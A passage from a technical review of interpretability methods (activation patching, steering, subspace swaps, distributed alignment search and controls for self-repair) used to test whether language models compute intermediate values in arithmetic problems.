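- Base: a = 3 + b, b = 2 + 1. Here b is 3 and the answer is 6.
- Donor: a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1. Here b is 5 and the answer is also 6.

If a patch carries over only the donor's b, the model adds it to the base problem's 3 and answers 8. Neither problem has that answer, so the model can't get 8 by copying a finished answer from the donor. The equation for b ends in 1 in both problems, so a patch at that token doesn't change the number written there.

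The table compares this donor with one that keeps the 3 and has a different answer.

| What the patch carries over | Donor a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1 (answer 6) | Donor a = 3 + b, b = 4 + 1 (answer 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the answer depends on | 6 | 6 |
| b | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| A copy of the 4 | 3 + (4 + 1) = 8 | 3 + (4 + 1) = 8 |
| The number added to b | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| That number and b | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
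| The finished answer | 6 | 8 |

The equal-answer donor distinguishes a patch that carries b from one that carries the answer. But if the patched run still answers 6, the patch may have carried nothing, the finished answer, or b together with the number added to it. A different-answer donor changes the output in the last two cases, but doesn't show which one occurred. If only the different-answer donor changes the output, the patch carries something, but not b on its own. Shalev Merin used both kinds of donor, with different results.

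A donor such as a = 2 + b, b = 4 + 1, with the answer 7, would separate more cases at once. The model would output 8 if the replacement carried over b, and 7 if it carried over the answer. Giving both problems the same answer is most useful when researchers replace only part of an activation, because the directions for b may overlap with those for the answer. If the answers are the same, this overlap can't introduce a different one.

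Neither donor in the table shows whether the transplanted activation carries b or a copy of the 4. Either value would lead to 8, because the model could add the 1 to the copy later.

### Why a successful patch does not identify the value

A whole activation contains all the information the model has gathered at that token. After the equation for b, this could include the 4, the 1, their sum, the number added to b and a first trace of the answer. The patch replaces all of these at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists replacing several values at once among the main risks of patching, along with creating states the model would never produce. In the equal-answer pair, for example, the inserted state may contain a copy of the donor's 1 while the base problem's text still has a 3 in that place.

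The contents of activations also change gradually with depth. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* tested causal graphs for X + Y + Z in GPT-2 small by swapping a large part of each activation. From layer 5 to layer 11, the graphs that add two of the numbers first had intermediate accuracy, and the network moved toward a state that fits the full sum. So a patch in the middle of the network may transfer a partial sum for some pairs of problems and the full sum for others.

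A successful whole-state patch therefore shows only that the answer depends on something in that state. A failed patch can be more informative because it replaces b however the state encodes it, even if researchers don't know which directions are involved.

### Early patching experiments on arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, applied patching to questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?". They mainly studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on whole numbers from 1 to 300. They replaced what a single attention block or MLP adds to the state at one token, rather than the whole state. This makes it easier to find where new information enters, but leaves everything from earlier layers in place.

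They scored each patch by its indirect effect. Let r be the donor's result and r′ the base's, and let P and P\* be the probabilities before and after the patch:

IE = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

A patch that doubles the probability of the donor's result and halves that of the base's result scores 1. The largest effects came from early MLPs at the two input numbers, attention at the last token in layers 11–18, and MLPs at the last token around layer 20.

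Stolfo and colleagues then chose pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the inputs should still have an effect in these pairs, while one that carries only the result should not. The MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token had accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale). In the pairs with the same result, their share fell to 4.4%. The attention blocks with the largest effect stayed the same. The MLP share fell similarly in three other models, for example from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B. They concluded that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that the late MLPs there produce the result.

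When the two problems have the same result, the formula counts any change in that result's probability as an effect. If q is the ratio of the probability after the patch to the probability before, the formula becomes (q − 1)² / 2q, which is positive whether the probability rises or falls. The researchers therefore also checked whether answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which a count of changed answers would not show. Patching the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 was most likely to turn wrong answers into right ones, whereas patching those at layers 14 to 17 was most likely to turn right answers into wrong ones.

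A problem with two numbers and one operation has no intermediate value, so most of these experiments concern only the final result. Stolfo and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on three-number questions, which raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7%. The share of the late MLPs at the last token rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, and it was still 13.6% when both problems in a pair had the same result. Something other than the final result therefore seems to pass through these MLPs, possibly an intermediate value or just the input numbers. The experiment doesn't show which, because the researchers did not score the answer that the model would give if it used an intermediate value carried over from the other problem.

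### Moving states from written solutions into direct answers

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched activations from written reasoning into direct-answer runs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 1,319 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each model received every question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the final number, so the base and the donor were the same question. The researchers stored the activation at every token of the written solution, at about half of the layers. They then inserted each activation separately at the last prompt token of the direct-answer run, at the layer it came from, and let the model write up to 400 tokens.

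| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when told to give only the answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with written steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The remarkable-looking result in the last row is the best of a very large number of attempts. A written solution of about 180 tokens, which is typical for Llama, yields nearly 3,000 patches per question. Individual patches in Llama succeeded 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer.

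More importantly, many patched runs did not answer directly. One question asks how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that eat twice a day, with 60 grams per feeding. Llama's written solution left out the number of cats and gave 6 days. When the researchers inserted the state from an early token, "need", into the direct-answer run, the model wrote a new solution that included all three cats and correctly gave 2 days.

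Successful patches often made the model write out its work, which its instructions had told it not to do. In Llama, patches that made the model write full steps succeeded 62.5% of the time, and those that made it write only equations succeeded 51.8% of the time. When the patched model gave just a final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly better than its 8.7% without a patch. These figures imply that only about a sixth of the successful patches led straight to an answer, while most of the rest made the model write out its work first.

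The source of the successful states also fits this explanation. In Llama, states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for states from the results of written calculations, such as the 13 in 16 − 3 = 13. If the patches worked mainly by supplying intermediate values, states from those results should have succeeded much more often. States from the first quarter of the solution also succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% versus 22.0%), even though much of the calculation had not yet been done at that point.

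As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each inserted state with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the correct answer in 20.7% of cases. The contents of the state matter, but about a fifth of the successes don't require them. Perhaps a disturbance at the last token is sometimes enough to make the model write out its steps despite the instruction.

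Mehrafarin and colleagues also measured how far each patch moved the model from its original answer. Their patch effect is (p − p̃) / p̃, where p and p̃ are the original answer's probabilities before and after the patch. It has the same form as the second term in Stolfo and colleagues' formula. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the effect is 17, whichever answer gains the lost probability. The score therefore helps to find sensitive positions but can't be used to identify which value moved.

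In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the states that had worked for a question and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then turned the last state of the direct-answer prompt to point in the resulting direction. This brought Llama's accuracy on GSM8K up to about the level it reaches with written reasoning. But the model still wrote steps such as "$21 + $50 = $71". Its responses averaged 39 tokens (down from 179), and Qwen's averaged 52 (down from 248).

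To find each direction, the researchers needed the question's written solution and correct answer. Averaging the directions for a task gave about the same mean accuracy as ordinary direct answers, as did a first attempt to predict the direction from the direct-answer prompt alone.

These experiments show that a model can continue successfully from a state inserted in the right place, but not that it forms such a state when it answers directly. The model produced the inserted states while reading its own written solution, which a direct-answer run doesn't have. A test of what the model computes unaided has to take its donor states from direct-answer runs, as Shalev Merin's equal-answer test does.

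## Changing only the intermediate value

A whole-state patch replaces everything an activation holds. To change only the value of 4 + 17 from 21 to 30 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, researchers have to know how the activation represents that value. Most methods assume that a value is represented along one or a few directions, so that moving the activation along them changes only that value.

### Finding the directions

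The simplest way to get directions is from a probe already trained to decode the value. A regression probe has a single weight vector **w**, which gives the direction **d** = **w** / |**w**|. For a classifier, Wang and colleagues subtract the average of its weight vectors from each one and use the space that the results span, which has nine dimensions for ten candidate digits.

However, the best weights for reading a value can differ from the direction along which the model stores it. Suppose an activation is **h** = a**u** + b**v**, where **u** = (1, 0) and **v** = (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads a and ignores b needs the weights **w** = (1, −0.75). Adding **w** to the activation raises a by 1.56 and lowers b by 0.94, because **w** ≈ 1.56**u** − 0.94**v**.

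Class means show more directly how activations change with a value. Researchers average the activations of all problems whose intermediate value is 20, then of all those where it is 21, and so on. They then subtract the overall average from each. But these averages also reflect anything else that differs between the groups. In small networks that Shalev Merin trained on prompts with several numbers, replacing the class-mean directions for one number also changed another number in 40–97% of pairs. Shalev Merin therefore fitted the directions for all the numbers together.

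Probes and class means find directions that vary with the value, whether or not the model uses them. Distributed alignment search, the method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, searches for use directly. It learns a change of coordinates, **z** = W**h**, intended to gather the value into a few coordinates of **z**. For each pair of problems, it replaces those coordinates with the donor's, converts back to an ordinary activation and lets the model finish. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the quantity that training minimises as

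L = −(1/N) Σ log P(predicted answer | base problem, altered activation)

Training changes only W and leaves the model fixed. The resulting directions must then work on new pairs. Because the search selects directions by whether they produce the predicted answer, it can find ones that the model never uses in normal runs.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes Jacobian-lens vectors from a thousand ordinary texts, without using math problems. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation affects the last layer's states at the same token and later ones, and averaged this over the texts. Combining the averages with the model's output weights gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the vector for "21" to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to write "21" now or later. The method works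 only for values that are single tokens, and a model might calculate with a 21 stored in some other form.

### Steering, swapping and removing

Steering adds a vector to the activation:

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**

The number α sets the size of the push. If **d** comes from a regression probe, the probe's reading changes by α|**w**|, so moving it from 21 to 30 requires α = 9 / |**w**|. Steering doesn't require a donor problem, so researchers can choose any target value.

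A subspace swap takes the new value from a donor:

**h**′ = **h** + P(**h**_donor − **h**)

Here P is the projection onto the chosen directions. If these are the columns of a matrix U, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then P = UUᵀ. With one direction, the swap adds (**d** · **h**_donor − **d** · **h**)**d** to **h**. The part of the activation at right angles to the chosen directions still comes from the base problem. The Jacobian-lens version uses no donor. It expresses part of the activation as an amount of the "21" vector plus an amount of the "30" vector, and exchanges the two amounts.

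Both methods can show that the answer depends on something along the chosen directions, and they allow an exact prediction. Removal is less specific:

**h**′ = **h** − P**h**

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether models rely on grammatical information, such as parts of speech, by removing it. One projection is often not enough, because a new probe may still find the property along another direction. The procedure therefore repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its directions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) stops when new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label. The researchers then measure how the model's behaviour has changed.

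*Amnesic Probing* applies the method only to decodable properties, on the grounds that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to read. This assumption is too strong, because ordinary probes often miss a copied digit that is certainly present. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also report that the method's repeated projections introduce unintended random changes, and that mean projection and LEACE remove information more selectively.

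Even a clean removal is of limited use in arithmetic, because the graph for the running example predicts 67 if the 21 becomes 30 but makes no prediction for a problem with no intermediate value. If the model answers 12 after the removal, it may have needed the 21, or the removal may have damaged something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly describes removal as a test of whether information matters to a behaviour, and patching as a test of whether it is enough to produce that behaviour.

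### An early steering experiment

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, steered Mistral-7B on four-digit additions. They trained a probe to read the base-2 logarithm of the model's own result from the last token of the question, then added the probe's direction at six neighbouring layers with α = 2. They counted steering as successful if the model wrote a larger number than before. Steering worked best at layers 14 to 19, where it succeeded 73% of the time, far more often than a baseline that pushed the activation along its own direction.

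This criterion is weak, since a push that scrambled the answer might make it larger about half the time. A sharper prediction is that a fixed push should multiply every result by the same factor, because the probe estimates a logarithm and the push raises that estimate by a fixed amount. More importantly, the researchers steered the final result. Adding two numbers involves no intermediate value, so the experiment shows that a direction influences the size of the output, but it can't show that the model uses an intermediate step.

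The same paper contains a better model for such a test. For 5678 + 1234 = 6912, Zhu and colleagues replaced the state at the digit 6 with the state from a problem whose first number was 9999. The model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. Replacing the state at the 7 instead gave 6932, or 5698 + 1234. Each change moved the answer by exactly the right amount. (Probes could also read the input numbers at all later tokens, but replacing the states at tokens other than numbers had almost no effect, except at the last one.)

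### What a consistent shift looks like

A convincing test of an intermediate value sets it to several targets and checks the exact answer each time. It also varies the steps that follow, because the same change in the value should then have a different effect:

| Value in place of 21 | Predicted answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Predicted answer to (4 + 17) × 3 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 37 |
| 15 | 37 | 52 |
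| 30 | 67 | 97 |
| 40 | 87 | 127 |

The original answers are 49 and 70. A direction that only adds 18 to the answer would give the expected 67 in the first problem but 88 instead of 97 in the second.

Changing the intermediate value should not change answers that don't depend on it. If the model says that 17 is the larger number in the brackets, setting the sum to 30 should not change that answer. Shalev Merin ran this kind of check on the question about the capital of a city's country. When both cities were in the same country, swapping the country's directions changed the answer no more often than swapping random directions.

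Random directions are a necessary comparison but an easy one to beat. Wang and colleagues note that a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional activation captures on average only k/n of any fixed variation. For nine directions in an activation of 2,048 numbers, that is 0.4%, so a random swap barely changes the activation. Fairer comparisons are a random steering vector of the same length as the real one, and the directions of another value that probes decode equally well.

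The directions that encode the answer need a separate comparison. In Shalev Merin's two-step equations, about 40% of the subspace for the first result lay within the subspace for the answer, which is why pairs of problems with the same answer are useful. Layer depth provides another check, since changing an intermediate value should take effect at earlier layers than changing the answer, as the Anthropic researchers found for unwritten facts.

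### How a sum can pass without existing

Sums can pass these tests even when the model never computes them. Take again the activation **h** = 4**u** + 17**v**, which holds only copies of the two inputs but lets a probe with weights **u** + **v** read 21. To raise the probe's reading by 9, steering has to add 4.5(**u** + **v**), because (**u** + **v**) · (**u** + **v**) = 2 when **u** and **v** have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation becomes

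**h**′ = 8.5**u** + 21.5**v**

The push has added 4.5 to each input. If the model combines its inputs only at the end, it now calculates (8.5 + 21.5) × 2 + 7 = 67, the predicted answer. A model that multiplies out the brackets also gets 67, from 17 + 43 + 7, without ever calculating the sum of the inputs.

A subspace swap has the same problem. With the donor 11**u** + 19**v**, the difference from the base is 7**u** + 2**v**, and its projection onto **u** + **v** is again 4.5(**u** + **v**). Removal also fails, because projecting out **u** + **v** leaves −6.5**u** + 6.5**v**, and a model that adds these copies gets 0 instead of 21 and answers 7. A researcher could wrongly conclude that removing the sum had disrupted the calculation.

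The false result holds for every target in the table and for both multipliers. Random directions would not reproduce it, and the activation does not contain the answer, so only a check on the inputs could reveal the mistake. For example, in (4 + 17) × 2 + 4, if the edit changes a real sum to 30, the answer should be 64. If the model instead reused the altered copy of the 4, now 8.5, in the last step, it would get 60 + 8.5 = 68.5. But the model might take the last 4 from that number's own token, and then the check would not detect the mistake.

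Products are less vulnerable to this problem if researchers score exact answers. A linear probe can approximate the product of two numbers from 1 to 20 by giving each input a weight of 10.5. Raising the probe's reading by 21 then adds 1 to each input. For 5 × 8 = 40, the target would be 61, but the altered inputs give 6 × 9 = 54. For 15 × 18 = 270, the target would be 291, but the altered inputs give 16 × 19 = 304. In both cases the answer moves in the right direction by the wrong amount, and Zhu and colleagues' criterion would still have counted this as a success.

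### Projecting out the copies

The fix is to find the directions for each input and project them out of the value's directions before the swap. In the example above, **u** + **v** lies in the space spanned by **u** and **v**, so nothing remains after the projection. The swap then has no effect, which is the correct result when the model stores no sum.

Now suppose that the model also stores the sum, along a third direction **s** at right angles to the other two:

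**h** = a**u** + b**v** + (a + b)**s**

When a and b vary over the same range, the class mean for the sum moves by 0.5**u** + 0.5**v** + **s** each time the sum increases by 1. A swap along this direction would change the copies of a and b as well as the sum. Projecting out **u** and **v** leaves **s**, which accounts for two-thirds of the direction's squared length, and a swap along **s** changes only the sum. After that swap, the model answers 67 if it uses the stored sum and still answers 49 if it works from the copies.

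If **s** overlaps with **u** and **v**, the projection also removes part of the real sum, and a swap along what remains could miss a value that the model uses. Researchers therefore need to report how much of the value's directions they kept.

Shalev Merin measured the effect of copies in Qwen2.5-7B, using equations of the form a = k ± b and b = d₁ ± d₂. The model wrote a short chain, such as "b = 5, a = 6", so these were not direct answers. The question was whether the state at the end of b's equation already contained the b that the model wrote six tokens later. That token is the digit d₂ itself. Shalev Merin replaced different parts of its state with those from another problem and counted how often the model wrote the other problem's b:

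| Part of the state that Shalev Merin replaced | Model writes the other problem's b |
|---|---|
| The whole state | 96% |
| The directions of the copied digit d₂ | 96% |
| The directions of b | 30% |
| The directions of b, with those of the copy projected out | 2% |

The 30% doesn't show that the model had worked out b before it began to write, because the copied digit's directions account for the whole effect of the state. Without them, b's directions do almost nothing. The projection kept 75–85% of b's directions, so the drop to 2% doesn't come from removing most of b. The same kind of swap does change b just before the model writes it.

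The copies in this experiment probably don't take the form 4**u** + 17**v**. When Shalev Merin tested copied digits in another model, each digit seemed to have its own code instead of a position along a line. The class means for b still partly describe the digits in this case, because problems in which b is 7 contain different digits on average from those in which b is 3. The class means match the digits imperfectly, which may explain why b's directions worked in only 30% of pairs.

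The paper that introduced distributed alignment search reports a related problem in a language experiment. It found directions that perfectly matched the relation between two words, such as whether one implies the other, but these directions could be broken down into representations of the two words themselves. In a second task, which asked whether two items were equal, the directions for equality could not be broken down in this way. A perfect score for a swap is therefore consistent with either a stored relation or the separate parts that determine it.

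### Directions that are normally dormant

A swap can also give the predicted answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that has three hidden numbers and simply outputs its input:

**h** = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

In normal runs, the input affects the output only through h₃. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, could change the output but is dormant because it is always 0 in these runs.

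Suppose the base input is 21, the donor input is 30, and the swap is along **d** = (1, 1, 0) / √2, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions. The activations differ by (9, 0, 9), and the part of this difference along **d** is (4.5, 4.5, 0). Adding that part to the base activation gives (25.5, 4.5, 21), so the output is 2 × 4.5 + 21 = 30, which is the donor's value, even though h₃ hasn't changed. This happens because the disconnected number differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant number.

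Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences about John and Mary like those in Zhang and Nanda's patching experiments. The model has to register which name comes first in order to complete the sentences with the right name. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the order of the names in the hidden activation of an MLP and another in the full state. Their main score is the fall in the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original preference. At 100%, the model no longer prefers either name.

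| What the researchers replaced | Fall in preference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The first two rows show a warning sign: replacing the whole MLP activation did not weaken the model's preference, but replacing one direction inside it did. Such combinations are easy to find in an MLP. This one has 3,072 hidden numbers and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the full state less prone to this problem, and most arithmetic studies make their swaps there.

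Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions and regard them as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons. In the tiny network, rotating the coordinates turns the supposedly false direction into the one that carries the input. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network, but reply that in a real model the rotation would have to mix different components.

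Wu and colleagues also argue that the check behind the third row of the table rejects genuine directions. The check keeps only the part of a direction that can affect the output. For h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using it for the swap moves the output only from 21 to 22.8.

This objection depends on the vector's length. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, it moves the output all the way to 30. But the misleading direction passes in the same way, because the network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), and the relevant part of both directions lies along it. The check can't distinguish them in this network. In a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions, the check can be more informative.

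The criticism of the measurements is more persuasive. Wu and colleagues treat the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that the preference score can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the score because several components often contribute to one result, and three shifts of this size together would change the answer. For an intermediate value, the share of answers that exactly match the prediction is the better measure, and 4.2% would be a poor result. But the tiny network gives the exact answer every time, so exact scoring doesn't rule out a dormant route.

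In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that change a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction fitted to one pair can simply make the model return the donor's answer. Researchers should fit each direction to many pairs and test it on others. In arithmetic, they should also test on combinations of numbers that don't appear in the training problems, for the same reason as with a probe.

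### Activations that no real problem produces

More broadly, steering can produce activations that did not occur in training, such as 8.5**u** + 21.5**v**. A whole-number problem cannot contain 8.5 or 21.5, so nothing in training determined how the model should respond to these values.

Subspace swaps use real donor values, but they can still create unrealistic combinations. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually leaves the normal region for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured such departures in real models for several common methods, including distributed alignment search. The problem can be worse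 with steering, because some experiments multiply a feature by up to 15.

Many departures from normal activations are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and some change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that how much harm a departure does depends on the claim being made. An unusual activation may be acceptable if the goal is only to control the output, but a claim about how the model works out 49 needs evidence from activations like those it normally produces.

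Distance from normal activations does not reliably reveal interventions that work for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every test sentence, but some interventions activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", those interventions tended to be closer to normal activations, and two measures of distance identified them worse than guessing, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46 where chance is 0.5.

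Distributed alignment search was especially likely to work through the pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the "he" or "she" task in models where the pathways caused unusual activity in single neurons, 81–100% of its successes came mostly through them. In GPT-2, a training penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

They also propose checking finished experiments by repeating the altered run while holding each later neuron within its range in normal runs with the same output. If the new answer disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This test worked well (0.82–1.00) when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal.

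In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being active outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% at the last token of a grammar task when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions most likely to be genuine. None of these tasks involved arithmetic, and the test can miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

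## Telling an unused value from a weak test

If a swap replaces 21 with 30 and the model still answers 49, the model may not use the 21 at that place, or the swap may have missed a value that the model does use.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) faced this problem with carries, such as the 1 that 7 + 5 passes to the next column. Probes could decode the carries in two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, both in the prompt and in the model's written working. Pushing activations along the probes' directions did not change the carry in the predicted way. Dalton then tested 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Changing activations along directions found by distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer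 in 1.6% of pairs in the earlier version and 12.5% in the final one. Replacing the entire activations of eight tokens at layer 27 never produced it.

Dalton points out that these failures fit several explanations, including a carry spread over many parts of the model, a nonlinear code, and an experiment in the wrong place. A nonlinear code can't explain why the whole-state patch failed, because that patch replaces the carry in whatever form those eight tokens hold it. But the model may already have read the carry at an earlier layer, or may read it from other tokens in its written working.

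### Five ways to miss a value

| Why a swap can miss a used value | Check |
|---|---|
| It changed the wrong token or layer | Patch the whole state at each token and layer to find where the answer changes |
| It changed the wrong directions | Compare it with a whole-state patch at the same place, and report how much of the value's directions the swap kept |
| The value is too faint for researchers to find its directions | Run the same swap on a value known to be used, with its signal weakened to the same level |
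| The model holds other copies of the value | Patch all the tokens that might hold it at once, or disable the main carrier and then test the others |
| Later layers restore the old value | Make the change again after every later layer |

Patching the whole state is the natural first step. If the patch leaves the answer unchanged, there is no effect for a subspace swap at the same place to detect. If the patch changes the answer but the swap does not, either the swap used the wrong directions or the answer depends on something else in the state, such as a copied input.

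The same comparison can expose a swap whose effect is too large. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that swapping a learned direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state that contains it, as in the GPT-2 experiments of Makelov and colleagues, and that the network does not produce such an effect itself. But the comparison checks only the size of the effect. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the swap through the dormant direction passes because it has exactly the same effect as a whole-state patch.

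Redundant copies are a particular problem for removal. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, avoids removal because if several features carry the same behaviour, the behaviour continues when one is removed. Pushing the activation along any one of those features still has a visible effect. A swap falls between the two, because the donor's value competes with the old value in the other copies.

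### Repair by later layers

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on sentences like those about John and Mary. When they disabled the attention heads that copy the right name, other heads partly compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing an entire attention layer also makes another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for it to develop backups.

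Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the correct next token without going through later parts of the model. If a head directly adds 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. They found repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

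Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation. The model rescales the final activation to a standard size before producing its output. Replacing an important attention head's output usually makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains, including other support for the correct token.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) argues that repair usually weakens an effect without hiding it. If backups replace 70% of a component's contribution, the figure it takes from *The Hydra Effect*, the remaining 30% is often still large enough to see.

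A newer explanation is that the backups don't switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from λ = 1, its normal value, to λ = −1, its value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict:

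E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of those. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight that opposes the main neurons' signal even in the normal run, and opposes it less as the signal shrinks.

Suppose a main neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Removing the neuron's signal also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the score falls by 3. A researcher who expected a fall of 5 would think that another part of the model had partly compensated for the loss.

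If intermediate values work the same way, counterweights should interfere less with swaps than with removals. A donor value that turns the 5 into −5 also turns the −2 into 2, so the total goes from 3 to −3, matching the donor problem. However, none of these experiments involved arithmetic, and separate copies of the old value could still weaken the swap's effect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backups. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified three main heads for copying names and eight backups. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely identifies the backups, with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their effect grows after the main heads are removed raises the score to 0.94. An arithmetic version would disable the token that mainly carries the 21 and then test the other tokens.

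Repair can also be almost complete. In Ouro-1.4B, which runs the same layers four times, Shalev Merin replaced the directions of the answer itself after the first loop, and the model wrote the donor's digit in only 0.9% of pairs. Repeating the replacement after each of the first three loops raised this to 91%. A failed swap after the first loop therefore doesn't show whether the model uses a value.

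### Trying the swap on known values

Shalev Merin set the criteria for the swap in advance. A value counts as used if swapping its directions produces the predicted answer at least 10 percentage points more often than swapping random directions, with a confidence interval above zero. It counts as unused if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Anything in between is unclear. If the positive control (usually a whole-state patch at the same place) fails, the test doesn't count.

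Two controls used Qwen2.5-7B on the two-step equations that it solves by writing b and then a. In the first, swapping b's directions one token before the model wrote b made it write the donor's b in 61% of pairs. In the second, Shalev Merin made the swap at the digit of b already written, and the a written four tokens later changed to the predicted one in 81% of pairs. Random directions had no effect in either control, and whole-state patches worked in 95% and 89% of pairs, respectively.

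These results show that the method can work, but both are close to guaranteed, because b is the next token in the first control and the token whose activation the swap changes in the second. Neither control shows that a swap can detect a value the model never writes.

The five small networks that Shalev Merin trained from scratch provide a harder control. Each prompt contains two numbers x and z with a plus or minus sign, then a semicolon, six filler tokens, a third number w and an equals sign. The network has to work out s = x ± z, look s up in a fixed table and add w to the result. Numbers run from 0 to 22, and sums wrap around after 22. For example, if x + z is 5 + 9 = 14, the table turns 14 into 3 and w is 6, the answer is 3 + 6 = 9. Because the table scrambles the sums, the network can't get the answer by adding up x, z and w at the end.

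Before trying the swap, Shalev Merin used distributed alignment search to find where the networks hold s. Exchanging s at the semicolon gave the predicted answer in 78–98% of new pairs, while exchanging x or z alone did so in at most 8%, so the semicolon holds the result and not just copies of the inputs. The swap being tested, which used directions fitted for all the numbers together, then beat random directions by 60 to 98 points at the semicolon in all five networks. A later run with plain class means beat them by 49 to 89 points. That run detected no use of s in five comparison networks, which saw the same kind of prompt but never needed x ± z.

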